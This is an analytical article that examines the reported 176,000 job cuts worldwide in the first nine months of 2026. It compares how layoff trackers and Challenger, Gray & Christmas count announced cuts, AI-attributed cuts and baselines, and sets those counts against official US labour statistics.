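# The count of 176,000 global job cuts in the first nine months of 2026

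## What the September 2026 reports said

In September 2026, several Indian news outlets reported that about 1.76 lakh (176,000) people worldwide had lost their jobs since January, and blamed artificial intelligence (AI) and corporate cost-cutting. A lakh is the Indian unit for 100,000. Indian outlets also group digits by lakh, so the 163,427 technology layoffs in IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) appear as 1,63,427.

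No official body keeps a worldwide count of job losses. Figures like this one come from layoff trackers, which are websites or firms that add up job cuts from news reports, company statements and legal notices. A job cut here means a position that an employer says it will eliminate, rather than a person who has lost a job. The announcement may come months before anyone leaves, and some announced cuts never happen.

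### The three reports

Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper from Kerala in southern India, reported the figure on 24 September under a headline that translates roughly as "1.76 lakh [176,000] people lost their jobs in nine months". The headline also attributes the losses to AI and cost-cutting, and adds that layoffs were continuing in other sectors as well as in tech. According to the summary, the losses occurred in various parts of the world over the first nine months of 2026, although September had a week left. Madhyamam described the number as reported, which suggests that it came from another source.

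NDTV, a broadcaster based in New Delhi, reported that job cuts were running about 70% above 2025 and had risen more than eightfold in two years. These comparisons are the hardest part of the coverage to check because the tracker behind them and the base periods are unknown. The 70% could compare January to September 2026 with the same months of 2025 or with the whole of 2025, and the second would mean a much steeper rise.

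WION, an English-language Indian news channel, disagreed about the cause, arguing that AI only partly explained the cuts. The 176,000 figure is consistent with either account, because a total of job cuts doesn't show why employers made them unless whoever compiled it selected the cuts by cause.

The employers behind the 176,000 cuts are also unknown, but another Indian tally from 2026 suggests what such a list might look like. NewsX (2026) reached "over 1.5 lakh" (150,000) job cuts with nine companies: about 30,000 each at the software company Oracle and the parcel carrier UPS, 12,000 to 24,000 at the Indian IT services firm TCS, 20,000 at the bank Citi, 16,000 at Amazon, 11,000 at Dell, 8,000 each at Meta and the oil company Chevron, and 7,000 at Microsoft. The total passes 1.5 lakh only with the upper figure for TCS, and comes to 142,000 with the lower one.

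The nine entries are also different kinds of number. NewsX described the UPS cuts as planned and the Oracle cuts as done, while the TCS entry is a fall in headcount. Two of the entries, Citi and TCS, may not belong to 2026. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025) has a Citi target of exactly 20,000 under 2024, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) has 12,000 TCS layoffs under 2025. Without these two entries, the sum drops to about 110,000, of which UPS's plans account for more than a quarter. This doesn't show that the 176,000 has the same faults, but it does show how easily a tally of this size can include cuts announced in earlier years and cuts not yet made.

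### What NDTV's percentages imply

The reported ratios help narrow down which figures NDTV may have been comparing. If 176,000 is 70% above the 2025 level, that level was about 103,500. If it is more than eight times the 2024 level, that level was below 22,000.

The 2024 number is very low for a count of tech job cuts, let alone all job cuts. Semjonova (2026) reports that Layoffs.fyi, a much-cited tracker of tech layoffs, recorded just under 153,000 for 2024, which would make 176,000 a rise of about 15%. The 2025 number is also questionable. *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026) reports that TradingPlatforms, another compiler of tech layoffs, counted 246,000 for that year. Measured against that count, the increase NDTV reported would be a decrease.

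A count of AI-attributed cuts could much more easily show an eightfold rise. These are job cuts for which the employer, or the tracker reading its statement, names AI as a reason. Employers seldom gave that reason in 2024, so any such series starts from a low base. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website with its own layoff tracker, puts the AI share of announced layoffs at 0.6% in 2024, 4.5% in 2025 and about 8% in the first quarter of 2026. Duarte's list, which covers AI-attributed cuts from every sector, has 42,698 for 2024, 150,606 for 2025 and 172,871 for 2026 up to 2 October.

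NDTV's figure of 176,000 probably did not come from that last total, 172,871, although the two are close. Duarte's numbers rise fourfold over two years and 15% over one, while NDTV's rise eightfold and 70%. A running total also should not fall from 176,000 on 24 September to 172,871 eight days later, barring a correction. One can say only that NDTV's ratios look like those of a narrow count, and that AI-attributed cuts are the obvious candidate.

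If so, the blame placed on AI needs re-examining. If a list includes only job cuts for which somebody has mentioned AI, every entry will appear to be caused by AI, whatever the real reasons were. The criteria for inclusion can also be broad. *AI Layoffs Tracker*, Lee's separate page on Layoffs.fyi, includes all layoffs that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the aim was to replace people with AI, to fund AI investment or to respond to a market that AI had disrupted. Job cuts made to pay for data centres would qualify, but they could also be described as cost-cutting, so the two causes Madhyamam gives may overlap a good deal.

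The 176,000 may also have begun as a count of tech jobs. Hindustan Times' *Over 175,000 tech jobs cut in 2026* (2026) appeared on 1 September, about three weeks before Madhyamam gave nearly the same number for tech and other sectors together. If both totals came from one tracker using the same rules, employers outside tech added almost nothing, which is hard to believe when other lists included companies like UPS and Citi. Either the outlets used different counts, or someone described a tech figure as covering other sectors too. The tech totals also differed widely and kept changing. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) gave 123,305, and by 28 November Sandle's *AI revolution comes at a human cost* (2026) put the year's tech cuts at more than 226,000.

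### How a tracker builds its total

Trackers mostly work from what companies say in public. Duarte reviewed company disclosures, earnings calls and major media reports. BusinessGhana's *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs* (2026) reports an early-2026 count of 45,363 tech layoffs by the financial research firm RationalFX, which drew on US legal notices, the news site TechCrunch and two other trackers, TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi. Because trackers use one another's data, two totals that agree are not necessarily independent evidence.

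The legal notices are WARN notices, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, the US law that requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers file them with state labour departments. They are firmer evidence than a press report because the law requires them and each gives the date the layoff takes effect. But they cover only the United States, and a tracker has to collect them state by state. Tech Jacks Solutions uses filings from 34 states. It has gathered about 5,500 notices since 2024, covering more than 290,000 workers, and has matched only about 750 of them to the companies it follows.

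Most employers that file a WARN notice never appear on the kind of list that makes headlines. Global tallies depend heavily on a few very large companies. Duarte's total for 2026 is based on 37 companies, and across the whole list more than 60% of the affected employees worked for companies with at least 100,000 staff. One large announcement, or one mistake about its date, can therefore change the annual figure by several per cent.

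A tally that combines press reports with legal notices can count the same jobs twice. A multinational may announce a global number of job cuts in January and file WARN notices for its American sites in March. Anyone adding the two sources together has to recognise that the January number already includes the jobs in the March filings.

### Announced cuts, completed cuts and attrition

Big employers often announce job cuts that they plan to carry out over years. In October 2025 the food company Nestlé said it would cut 16,000 jobs over two years (Fortune, 2025). A month later the computer maker HP said it expected to lay off between 4,000 and 6,000 people by the end of its 2028 fiscal year (Fortune, 2025).

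Duarte counts a multi-year target in full in the year it was announced. He splits entries that cover several rounds, so the 14,000 corporate jobs Amazon cut in late 2025 count toward 2025 and the 16,000 it cut in January 2026 count toward 2026. A 2026 total compiled this way therefore includes people who will still have their jobs in 2027 and leaves out people who lost their jobs in 2026 under a plan from 2025. Madhyamam wrote that 1.76 lakh people had lost their jobs, which fits a count of completed departures, but if its source was an ordinary tracker, some of those people had not left yet.

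Announced cuts can sometimes be checked against actual headcounts. The telecoms company Verizon announced more than 13,000 job cuts in November 2025, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog recorded 10,300 fewer jobs there in that quarter. The rest may have gone later, or new hires may have offset some of the departures, but headcount alone does not show which.

Companies can also shrink by attrition, which means not replacing people who resign or retire. Trackers do not aim to count attrition, but their totals include it when an employer announces one number for all departures. At the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, attrition made up about 2,000 of an announced 5,000 departures, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Attrition may also explain the wide range that NewsX gave for TCS, if the lower end counts only the 12,000 layoffs and the upper end counts the whole fall in headcount. More often,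 trackers miss attrition entirely, because a company that stops hiring for two years can lose a tenth of its staff without announcing any job cuts.

### Gross job cuts and net employment

The 176,000 figure is a gross count of positions that employers eliminated or said they would eliminate. It does not subtract the people they hired. Net employment, the number of people in work after all hiring and departures, can rise even in a year of heavy job cuts.

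Hires and layoffs both far exceed any tracker's total. In an article for the polling firm Gallup, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell cite 5.5 million hires and 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in the United States in March 2026. The global nine-month count is less than a tenth of the American layoffs and discharges in that one month. Most of those are small, local or routine, and no journalist writes about them. A tracker's total is therefore a poor guide to how many people lose their jobs. It better reflects changes in what large, closely watched companies are announcing.

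Gallup's own survey also found both cuts and hiring. In the first quarter of 2026, about 21% of US employees said their employer was letting people go and reducing its workforce, while 34% said their employer was hiring and expanding, and 45% reported no change. The share reporting cuts had nearly tripled between mid-2022 and the third quarter of 2025.

Israel Innovation Authority's *High Tech Employment Survey* (2026) covers hiring, layoffs and resignations in Israel's tech industry. In the first half of 2026, 94% of the companies surveyed reported recruitment and 81% reported layoffs. New recruits came to 8% of employees, layoffs to 2.8% and resignations to 4.3%, so staff numbers probably grew by around 1%, although a layoff tracker would make the industry look as if it were shrinking. The Authority also noticed that after a round of layoffs, some of the remaining employees resigned because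 they were afraid of being in the next one, and no layoff tracker records those resignations.

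## Why layoff trackers give different totals

On 1 September 2026, Hindustan Times reported more than 175,000 tech job cuts over eight months. The next day, Free Press Journal printed a Layoffs.fyi total of 123,305 for the same industry and period, more than 50,000 lower.

Four trackers supply most of the tech totals in the press. Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp each keep a running list of job cuts. RationalFX and TradingPlatforms combine those two lists with WARN notices and news reports. All four cover much the same announcements, but they differ on whether to count planned cuts before anyone has left and on which number to enter when a company has not given one.

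### Who runs the trackers and how they count

Layoffs.fyi is largely the work of Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco. He began it in March 2020 to help people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic find companies that were hiring. It now covers more than 4,400 layoffs at over 2,900 tech companies. Lee explains in *About Layoffs.fyi* that he adds a layoff if the media have reported it, the company has announced it or he has verified it another way, and that every entry links to a source. He leaves out rumours, and warns that his totals are probably too low as a result.

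TrueUp is a job search platform, so people looking at layoffs are potential users of its main service. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) says TrueUp's total includes both people already laid off and people covered by announced cuts. Gonzales (2026), in the TechRepublic article *Tech Layoffs 2026*, adds that the total is not a count of completed layoffs and that many of the jobs may not be technical.

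The other two firms have no obvious connection to employment. LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) calls RationalFX a foreign exchange comparison site, and HR Dive (2026) calls TradingPlatforms a UK firm that connects people with brokers. Both give their layoff data away. RationalFX put its full ranking of companies on Google Drive, according to ITEdgeNews' *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026). TradingPlatforms lets anyone reuse its dataset with attribution, according to Africa Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026).

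The firms presumably get publicity in return, since every article that uses their numbers names them. This gives them a reason to publish often, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. TradingPlatforms published at least six sets of figures between April and August, including the July total of 160,377 in Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026).

The same layoff can appear in WARN databases, TrueUp, TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi with different dates and sizes, so both firms have to match the entries and settle on one number for each company. They can then sort the cuts by industry, country and whether AI played a part. Of these steps, matching affects the total most and is the least visible to outsiders.

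The two firms share sources, so their similar totals are unsurprising. According to IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026), RationalFX counted 80,000 tech job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, and TradingPlatforms counted just over 80,000. For 2025, RationalFX counted 244,851, according to Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*, while TradingPlatforms and TrueUp both had about 246,000. TradingPlatforms may have taken that total from TrueUp.

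It did not do so for early 2026. TrueUp had recorded 135,700 cuts by mid-May, including nearly 16,000 in May and 18,600 in April, which leaves about 101,000 for the first quarter. That is about 20,000 more than either firm found, although both used TrueUp as a source.

### Why one company can have several totals

Oracle made the largest cuts in tech in 2026, but trackers give different totals for them. Layoffs.fyi lists about 21,000, TradingPlatforms 25,254 and TrueUp 30,000. TradingPlatforms also changed its own figure, from 25,254 on 26 June to 25,754 on 2 July, when Dayanand noted that it included a recent round of about 600 cuts in Romania. By 8 August the figure was back at 25,254, either because TradingPlatforms had withdrawn the addition or because it had reused an old number.

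Totals differ more when trackers treat planned cuts differently. The IT services company Cognizant is cutting "up to 15,000" jobs under a restructuring plan called Project Leap. TradingPlatforms ranked Cognizant third in tech for 2026, so it probably counted the full 15,000. Layoffs.fyi probably did not, because Free Press Journal's account of its list of the largest cuts goes straight from Amazon (17,267) to Dell (11,000).

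Like Duarte, the 2025 compilation in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog assigns a multi-year plan to a single year. It used the same four kinds of source and lists all 5,000 departures from STMicroelectronics' three-year plan.

Dell's entry on Layoffs.fyi has the opposite problem, because it appears to count departures from 2025 in the 2026 total. Dell had 97,000 employees on 31 January 2026, 11,000 fewer than a year earlier. *The Layoffs List of 2026* (2026) notes that this fall includes attrition as well as layoffs. Lee's 11,000 is very likely the same number. If so, 11 of the 12 months it covers were in 2025, and it includes people who resigned or retired. Without Dell, the Layoffs.fyi total on 2 September would have been about 112,000, which is below the 122,606 for 2025, so the news that 2026 had already overtaken 2025 depended on this entry.

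Microsoft's layoffs are an example of the effect of Lee's rule against unverified reports. At the start of July, TradingPlatforms entered about 5,500 Microsoft job cuts that the company had not confirmed. Microsoft then announced around 4,800, and Layoffs.fyi lists roughly that number.

The totals also depend on how the tech sector is defined. These trackers go by the employer's industry, not the employee's occupation, so a count of tech companies would include warehouse jobs at Amazon but not the hundreds of IT jobs cut in May by General Motors, a carmaker. TradingPlatforms' figure of 16,600 for Amazon seems to combine 16,000 corporate jobs with about 600 at a logistics site in Homestead, Florida, which the firm presumably found in a WARN notice. Adding the two was correct because the warehouse jobs were not among the corporate ones. Adding WARN notices for Amazon's corporate offices would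 have counted the same people twice. However, the Homestead cuts were not due to start until 2 July, and Amazon expects about 1,000 jobs to return when it reopens the site in 2028.

HR Dive reported TradingPlatforms' figures of 121,072 job cuts for the United States and 2,577 for India, and compared them with the two countries' populations. But Cognizant, which has more than 250,000 employees in India, expected the largest share of its cuts to fall there, and those cuts could hardly fit into a total of 2,577. TradingPlatforms must be assigning cuts to the country where a company has its headquarters, so a Cognizant employee laid off in Chennai counts toward the U.S. total.

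These large companies explain only about 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 job cuts by which TradingPlatforms' total for 8 August exceeded the Layoffs.fyi total for 2 September. Cognizant, Oracle and Microsoft add about 20,000 to the TradingPlatforms total, but Dell and a slightly higher Amazon figure add almost 12,000 to the Layoffs.fyi total. The remaining 32,000 or so probably come from smaller companies that Lee had not listed, so his warning about an undercount seems justified.

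### The 2026 totals side by side

The 196,000 in Gonzales's headline comes from TrueUp, whose total was 196,349 on 23 October. The 175,000 in Hindustan Times probably also comes from TrueUp. If TrueUp's total rose steadily from 135,700 in mid-May to its 23 October figure, it would have been about 177,000 on 1 September. TradingPlatforms' total would have reached only about 170,000 by then if it had kept its midsummer pace.

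Madhyamam's figure of 176,000 for 24 September could have come from either TradingPlatforms or TrueUp, although neither tracks job cuts outside tech. By the same arithmetic, TradingPlatforms would have reached about 175,000 by that date, and TrueUp would have passed 176,000 around the start of September.

Pudhari, a Marathi-language newspaper, printed a lower total in November than in October because the later article used older data. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Shelke, 2026), published on 28 October, reported more than 134,000 tech job cuts, or 459 a day. At that rate, it takes 292 days to reach 134,000, which suggests its count ran to about 19 October. A second article with the same title (Shelke, 2026), published on 30 November, reported 129,488 cuts at 296 companies, but counted only up to 7 September, 12 weeks before it appeared. Both totals are consistent with Layoffs.fyi, which listed 289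 companies on 2 September.

However, the Layoffs.fyi total does seem to have fallen once. On 11 September, *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Bajpai, 2026), an article in the Hindi edition of Business Standard, reported more than 128,000 cuts at 299 companies. That was three more companies than four days earlier, but at least several hundred fewer jobs. If both articles copied the site correctly, Lee must have lowered or removed an entry in between.

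Layoffs.fyi keeps revising a year's total after the year ends. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* gave its total for 2025 as 122,549 job cuts at 257 companies. By September 2026, the total was 122,606 at 278 companies. The increase of 21 companies but only 57 job cuts suggests that Lee had no number for most of the added companies or had reduced other entries.

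| Tracker | Count as of (2026) | Tech job cuts since January | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationalFX | 18 February | about 30,000 | LeadDev |
| RationalFX | end of March | 80,000 | ITEdgeNews |
| TradingPlatforms | end of March | more than 80,000 | IANS |
| TrueUp | mid-May | 135,700 | CFO Brew |
| TradingPlatforms | 2 July | 153,965 | Dayanand |
| TradingPlatforms | July | 160,377 | Compare the Cloud |
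| TradingPlatforms | 8 August | 163,427 | IANS |
| Probably TrueUp | 1 September | more than 175,000 | Hindustan Times |
| Layoffs.fyi | 2 September | 123,305 | Free Press Journal |
| Probably Layoffs.fyi | 7 September | 129,488 | Shelke |
| Probably Layoffs.fyi | 11 September | more than 128,000 | Bajpai |
| Probably Layoffs.fyi | about 19 October | more than 134,000 | Shelke |
| TrueUp | 23 October | 196,349 | Gonzales |
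| Unknown | 28 November | more than 226,000 | Sandle |

The last row would fit TrueUp's count only if job cuts were unusually high in November. At TrueUp's average pace since May, its count would have reached about 210,000 by then.

### How the baseline decides the trend

How bad 2026 looks for tech jobs depends a good deal on which tracker's 2025 total it is compared with. Layoffs.fyi passed its 2025 total at the start of September. At that pace, its count would reach about 184,000 by the end of the year, 50% above 2025. TradingPlatforms' total for 8 August, projected in the same way, comes to about 271,000, only 10% above its 2025 total of 246,000.

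Full-year projections also depend on when they are made. In June, TradingPlatforms expected about 306,000 job cuts by the end of the year, a rise of 24%. Oracle's cuts had made the spring unusually heavy, and the summer was quieter. TrueUp's total for 23 October implies about 242,000 for the full year, slightly fewer than it counted in 2025. Within three months, a journalist could therefore have reported a 50% rise, a 10% rise or no rise, each based on a correct figure from a well-known tracker.

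Job cuts in 2026 look milder when compared with 2024. Layoffs.fyi counted 152,922 cuts in 2024, and its 2026 total was still below that in late October. *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (Cohen, 2025) gives RationalFX's 2024 count as 280,991, which is more than any tracker in the table has recorded for 2026.

The number of companies listed has changed more than the number of jobs cut. Layoffs.fyi listed 551 companies in 2024 and 278 in 2025, so the average cut per company rose from about 280 jobs to about 440. It was about 430 in the first eight months of 2026. Part of the change may reflect which layoffs Lee managed to record, since small ones are easier to miss, but the figures are consistent with fewer and larger cuts.

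### Checking the 70% and eightfold rises

NDTV's 70% rise implies a 2025 total of about 103,500, which is lower than any full-year tech total for that year. Layoffs.fyi is the closest, at 122,606, but its 2026 total in September was about 128,000, not 176,000. A 70% rise from the Layoffs.fyi baseline would require a current total from another source.

A comparison with the same months of 2025 works better. RationalFX had counted 90,471 tech job cuts by 13 June 2025 (Cohen, 2025). TradingPlatforms had counted 153,965 by 2 July 2026, which is 70% more. The two firms use much the same sources, but the 2026 count covers 19 more days. At the year's average pace, those days would add about 16,000 job cuts, and without them the rise is closer to 50%.

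Most of this rise had disappeared by autumn. The compiled count had reached 184,000 by 21 October 2025, and TrueUp's 196,349 for 23 October 2026 is only 7% higher. More than 60% of the job cuts in RationalFX's 2025 total came after mid-June, so a year-to-date comparison was bound to look worse in summer than in autumn. NDTV's 70% could have been a fair description of tech in early summer, but it would have been badly out of date by late September.

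Changing the dates does not explain the eightfold rise. That claim requires a 2024 baseline of at most 22,000, which is one-seventh of what Layoffs.fyi counted and less than a tenth of what RationalFX counted. Together, NDTV's two ratios also imply that job cuts grew almost fivefold between 2024 and 2025, but Layoffs.fyi counted 20% fewer cuts in 2025 and RationalFX counted 13% fewer.

One possible explanation is that the tracker behind NDTV's figures covered few companies in 2024 and many more by 2026. RationalFX recorded 18,500 job cuts at Dell in 2024 and about 15,000 each at Intel and Amazon. Any two of these exceed the tracker's total of 22,000, so it must have missed at least two of the three largest tech layoffs of the year. That seems unlikely unless it started near the end of 2024, in which case the eightfold rise mainly reflects its late start. This explanation does not work if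 the tracker was Layoffs.fyi, which has run since 2020 and listed far more companies in 2024 than in 2026.

The other explanation is that NDTV's ratios describe only AI-attributed cuts. This matches the direction of the change, because Duarte's list of such cuts grew three and a half times between 2024 and 2025, while the counts of all tech job cuts fell. It also fits Madhyamam's mention of other sectors, since Duarte's list includes finance, logistics and retail.

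Tech-only lists of AI-attributed cuts are too small to be the source of the 176,000 figure. TradingPlatforms' count stood at 91,215 in August, according to IANS. Lee's separate AI page cannot have reached 176,000, because his total for all tech layoffs was about 128,000. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted 112,713 AI-attributed cuts in the United States alone by October, so a worldwide list covering every sector could have reached 176,000.

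Duarte's list has the right size and scope, but it shows a fourfold rise since 2024 instead of an eightfold one. Most of the difference comes from one entry, Citi's target of 20,000 job cuts, which makes up almost half of Duarte's 2024 total. Without it, that total would be about 22,700, and 176,000 is 7.8 times that. So a similar list with a different rule for multi-year targets could come very close to NDTV's eightfold rise.

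AI-attributed cuts would not account for the 70% rise unless Duarte's 2025 total were about 47,000 lower, and it isn't clear which entries would have to be removed. They are still the more likely explanation, because they require a few large entries to be sorted differently, while the coverage explanation requires a tracker to have missed most of 2024. If so, the eightfold rise shows how much more often employers and journalists were linking job cuts to AI, but shows little about whether the number of job cuts had gone up.

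## Whether job cuts rose outside technology

US employers outside tech announced far fewer job cuts from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) records 529,914 announced cuts across all sectors, down 41% from a year earlier, even though tech cuts rose by 52%. Excluding tech and government, cuts fell by about 29%.

Employers pay Challenger, an outplacement firm, to help the people they lay off find new jobs. Its monthly count of job cuts goes back to at least 1993 and covers 30 industries, including sectors that Layoffs.fyi and the other tech trackers leave out.

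### How Challenger makes its count

CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, says Challenger's count tallies layoff announcements from state labour departments' data on mass layoffs, which suggests that the count uses WARN notices. Challenger must also use company statements, because its November report cites a plan by the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble that runs to 2030, far beyond the period that a WARN notice covers.

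Like the tech trackers, Challenger's count mixes layoffs with attrition and near-term cuts with long-term ones. It misses jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period. It can also include withdrawn vacancies and dropped hiring plans (CME Group, 2025). Challenger doesn't adjust for the time of year, so the fairest comparison is with the same month a year earlier.

Monthly totals also vary widely, from 97,006 in May 2026 to 33,429 in July. Fortune (2025) called the data volatile, and labour market watchers quoted in The Spokesman-Review called Challenger a "poor predictor of future labor market conditions". Its predictive value matters less here, because this section is about the cuts employers announced, not future conditions.

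### How the federal cuts of 2025 distort the comparison

Government job cuts fell by about 273,000, which accounts for three-quarters of the 41% fall in the overall total. Challenger counted 295,273 government job cuts from January to August 2025 and 22,229 in the same months of 2026. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, made large cuts to the federal workforce.

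Excluding government and tech, job cuts fell 29%, from 494,850 in January to August 2025 to 352,559 in the same months of 2026. With tech included, the fall was only 15%, from 597,089 to 507,685, because tech cuts rose from 102,239 to 155,126.

Even without the government sector, the 2025 baseline includes some effects of DOGE. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 20,976 further cuts at private and non-profit employers through November 2025 to the loss of federal funding. These cuts are too few to explain a fall of more than 140,000.

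Comparing 2026 with 2024 avoids the problem, because DOGE did not yet exist in 2024. US employers announced 722,566 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2024, including 130,701 in tech. The total for the same months of 2026 was 692,510, including 178,450 in tech (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts outside tech therefore fell by 13% over two years, while tech cuts rose by 37%. However, Challenger's total for January to August 2026 was nearly three times the 179,506 cuts it counted in the same months of 2022, when employers were still short of staff after the pandemic.

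### What changed in the autumn

Announced cuts stayed low in September and October. Employers announced 43,281 in September, which brought the nine-month total to 573,195, according to CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026). They announced 43,994 in October, the fewest for that month since 2023, according to Bramwell's *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (2026). In November they announced 75,321, which was 71% more than in October and 6% more than in November 2025.

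The table compares Challenger's totals before and after these three months. The last entry is a range because Challenger's count of government job cuts for January to November 2025 must lie between 295,273, the count through August, and 308,167, the full-year total that CME Group reported.

| Sector | Jan–Aug 2026 | Change on 2025 | Jan–Nov 2026 | Change on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 529,914 | −41% | 692,510 | −41% |
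| Government | 22,229 | −92% | 23,794 | −92% |
| Technology | 155,126 | +52% | 178,450 | +16% |
| Transportation | 42,279 | +271% | 45,685 | +172% |
| Consumer products | 28,574 | −20% | 51,131 | +18% |
| Food | 22,367 | +75% | 41,912 | +23% |
| FinTech | 7,347 | +305% | 15,034 | +254% |
| Warehousing | 18,589 | −55% | 21,355 | −77% |
| Retail | 13,369 | −84% | 20,932 | −77% |
| All except government and technology | 352,559 | −29% | 490,266 | −31% to −32% |

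The increase in tech job cuts over 2025 shrank from 52% to 16% in three months because tech companies had announced about 51,000 cuts between September and November 2025, compared with about 23,000 in the same months of 2026. Most of the 2026 increase came earlier in the year. In May alone, tech companies announced 38,242 cuts, according to a CME Group (2026) summary, a quarter of the sector's total through August.

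### Transportation, food, consumer goods and retail

Employers in nine of the 30 industries Challenger tracks announced more cuts through November than in the same months of 2025. Besides technology, the industries were transportation, consumer products, food, FinTech, insurance, aerospace and defence, apparel, and chemicals.

The rise in transportation cuts may be due to one company, the parcel carrier UPS, which had about 30,000 planned cuts on NewsX's list. If Challenger put all of those under transportation, the rest of the sector announced about 15,700 cuts through November, slightly fewer than the 16,777 it had announced by then in 2025. Challenger blamed higher costs and changing trade conditions.

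A parcel carrier could also reasonably count as a warehousing company, and warehousing cuts fell by 77%. Although transportation cuts rose, cuts in the two sectors combined fell by nearly 40%. That fall also depends on a few big announcements, since Challenger's percentages imply that warehousing companies announced around 50,000 cuts in autumn 2025.

The evidence for a real increase is stronger in the food industry. In the first 11 months of the year, food companies announced 27,060 cuts in 2024, 34,165 in 2025 and 41,912 in 2026. The meat producer Tyson made nearly a third of the industry's 7,982 cuts in August and attributed them to a historic shortage of cattle. More factory jobs were due to be cut in December, when Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream planned to lay off 2,346 workers in California and Maryland, according to WARN notices cited by Blake (2026) in *List of companies laying off employees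 in December*.

Job cuts at consumer products companies were 20% below their 2025 level in August and 18% above it by the end of November. Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder accounted for much of the sector's 10,057 cuts in August. In November the sector announced 16,807, its highest monthly total since at least 2012, after Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, led all states that month with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger probably counted most of the planned cuts in Ohio because the head office is there, regardless of where the jobs were.

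Retailers, by contrast, announced fewer job cuts than in 2025. They had announced 91,954 by November 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, while they dealt with weak demand and uncertainty over tariffs. In 2026 they announced 20,932, which is also 45% below the 2024 figure, so the fall is more than a return to normal after a bad year. The drop of 71,000 from 2025 is large enough to offset the combined increase of about 69,000 in transportation, consumer products, food, FinTech, insurance, and aerospace and defence.

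Even with retail excluded along with government and technology, the remaining sectors announced 18% fewer job cuts in January to August than a year earlier. Over those months, announced cuts fell 49% at financial firms and 62% at telecoms companies.

### Whether November was a turning point

Job cuts outside technology did rise in November, when employers announced 68,372, 16% more than a year earlier. Insurers announced 5,711, more than in any other month on Challenger's records, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. Health care companies announced 7,345, partly because of changes to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

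The increase depends heavily on consumer products. If that sector had announced no more cuts than in November 2025, the total outside tech would have been about 54,000, which is 9% lower than a year earlier. If most of the sector's cuts come from Procter & Gamble's plan, they are also spread over years. But the November 2025 figure also included an outlier of 15,139 telecoms cuts, mainly from Verizon. Fourteen industries, slightly fewer than half of those Challenger tracks, announced more cuts than a year earlier.

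According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, thought the change was partly in companies' reasons for cutting jobs, with consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as tech companies, now citing AI. One month is not enough to tell whether these industries are starting a longer round of cuts.

### Why a US count can exceed a worldwide one

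Challenger had counted 155,126 tech job cuts in the United States by the end of August. Two days later, Layoffs.fyi's worldwide count was lower, at 123,305, because the two organisations count different things.

Lee's total excludes unconfirmed cuts, while Challenger's includes long-term plans, attrition and vacancies that employers don't plan to fill. Challenger also describes its figures as cuts by "U.S.-based employers", so they may include jobs that American companies cut in other countries, such as India or Ireland.

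The definition of tech probably doesn't explain the gap. Challenger counts FinTech and telecoms separately from technology, and the two sectors together announced nearly 15,000 cuts by August. Adding those cuts to its tech figure would widen the gap.

Challenger's total for 2025 was also higher than Layoffs.fyi's, by 27%, almost the same margin as in August 2026. In 2024 Challenger's total was probably lower, since it had counted only 130,701 cuts through November, while Layoffs.fyi counted 152,922 for the full year. Lee listed fewer companies for 2025, possibly because he missed small layoffs that Challenger still picked up from state notices. That would also explain why tech cuts fell from 2024 to 2025 on Layoffs.fyi but rose in Challenger's reports.

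TrueUp, which also counts planned cuts, comes much closer to Challenger. Its worldwide total in late October was about 196,000, according to Gonzales, compared with Challenger's total of about 171,500 for the United States. The worldwide total may be higher by only this much because most of the largest tech employers are American and both trackers may include those companies' overseas staff.

### What official figures show

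Official statistics also cover the routine layoffs that trackers miss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month about job openings, hires and departures. In October 2026, US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people and hired 5.4 million, while 3.3 million resigned, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Layoffs were 324,000, or about 17%, lower than in October 2025.

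October's 1.6 million layoffs and discharges were in line with other months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) also reports 1.6 million for January, and the figure was 1.7 million in the Bureau's February and July releases. About 1% of employees lose their jobs this way in a month, a rate that Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, described as near historic lows.

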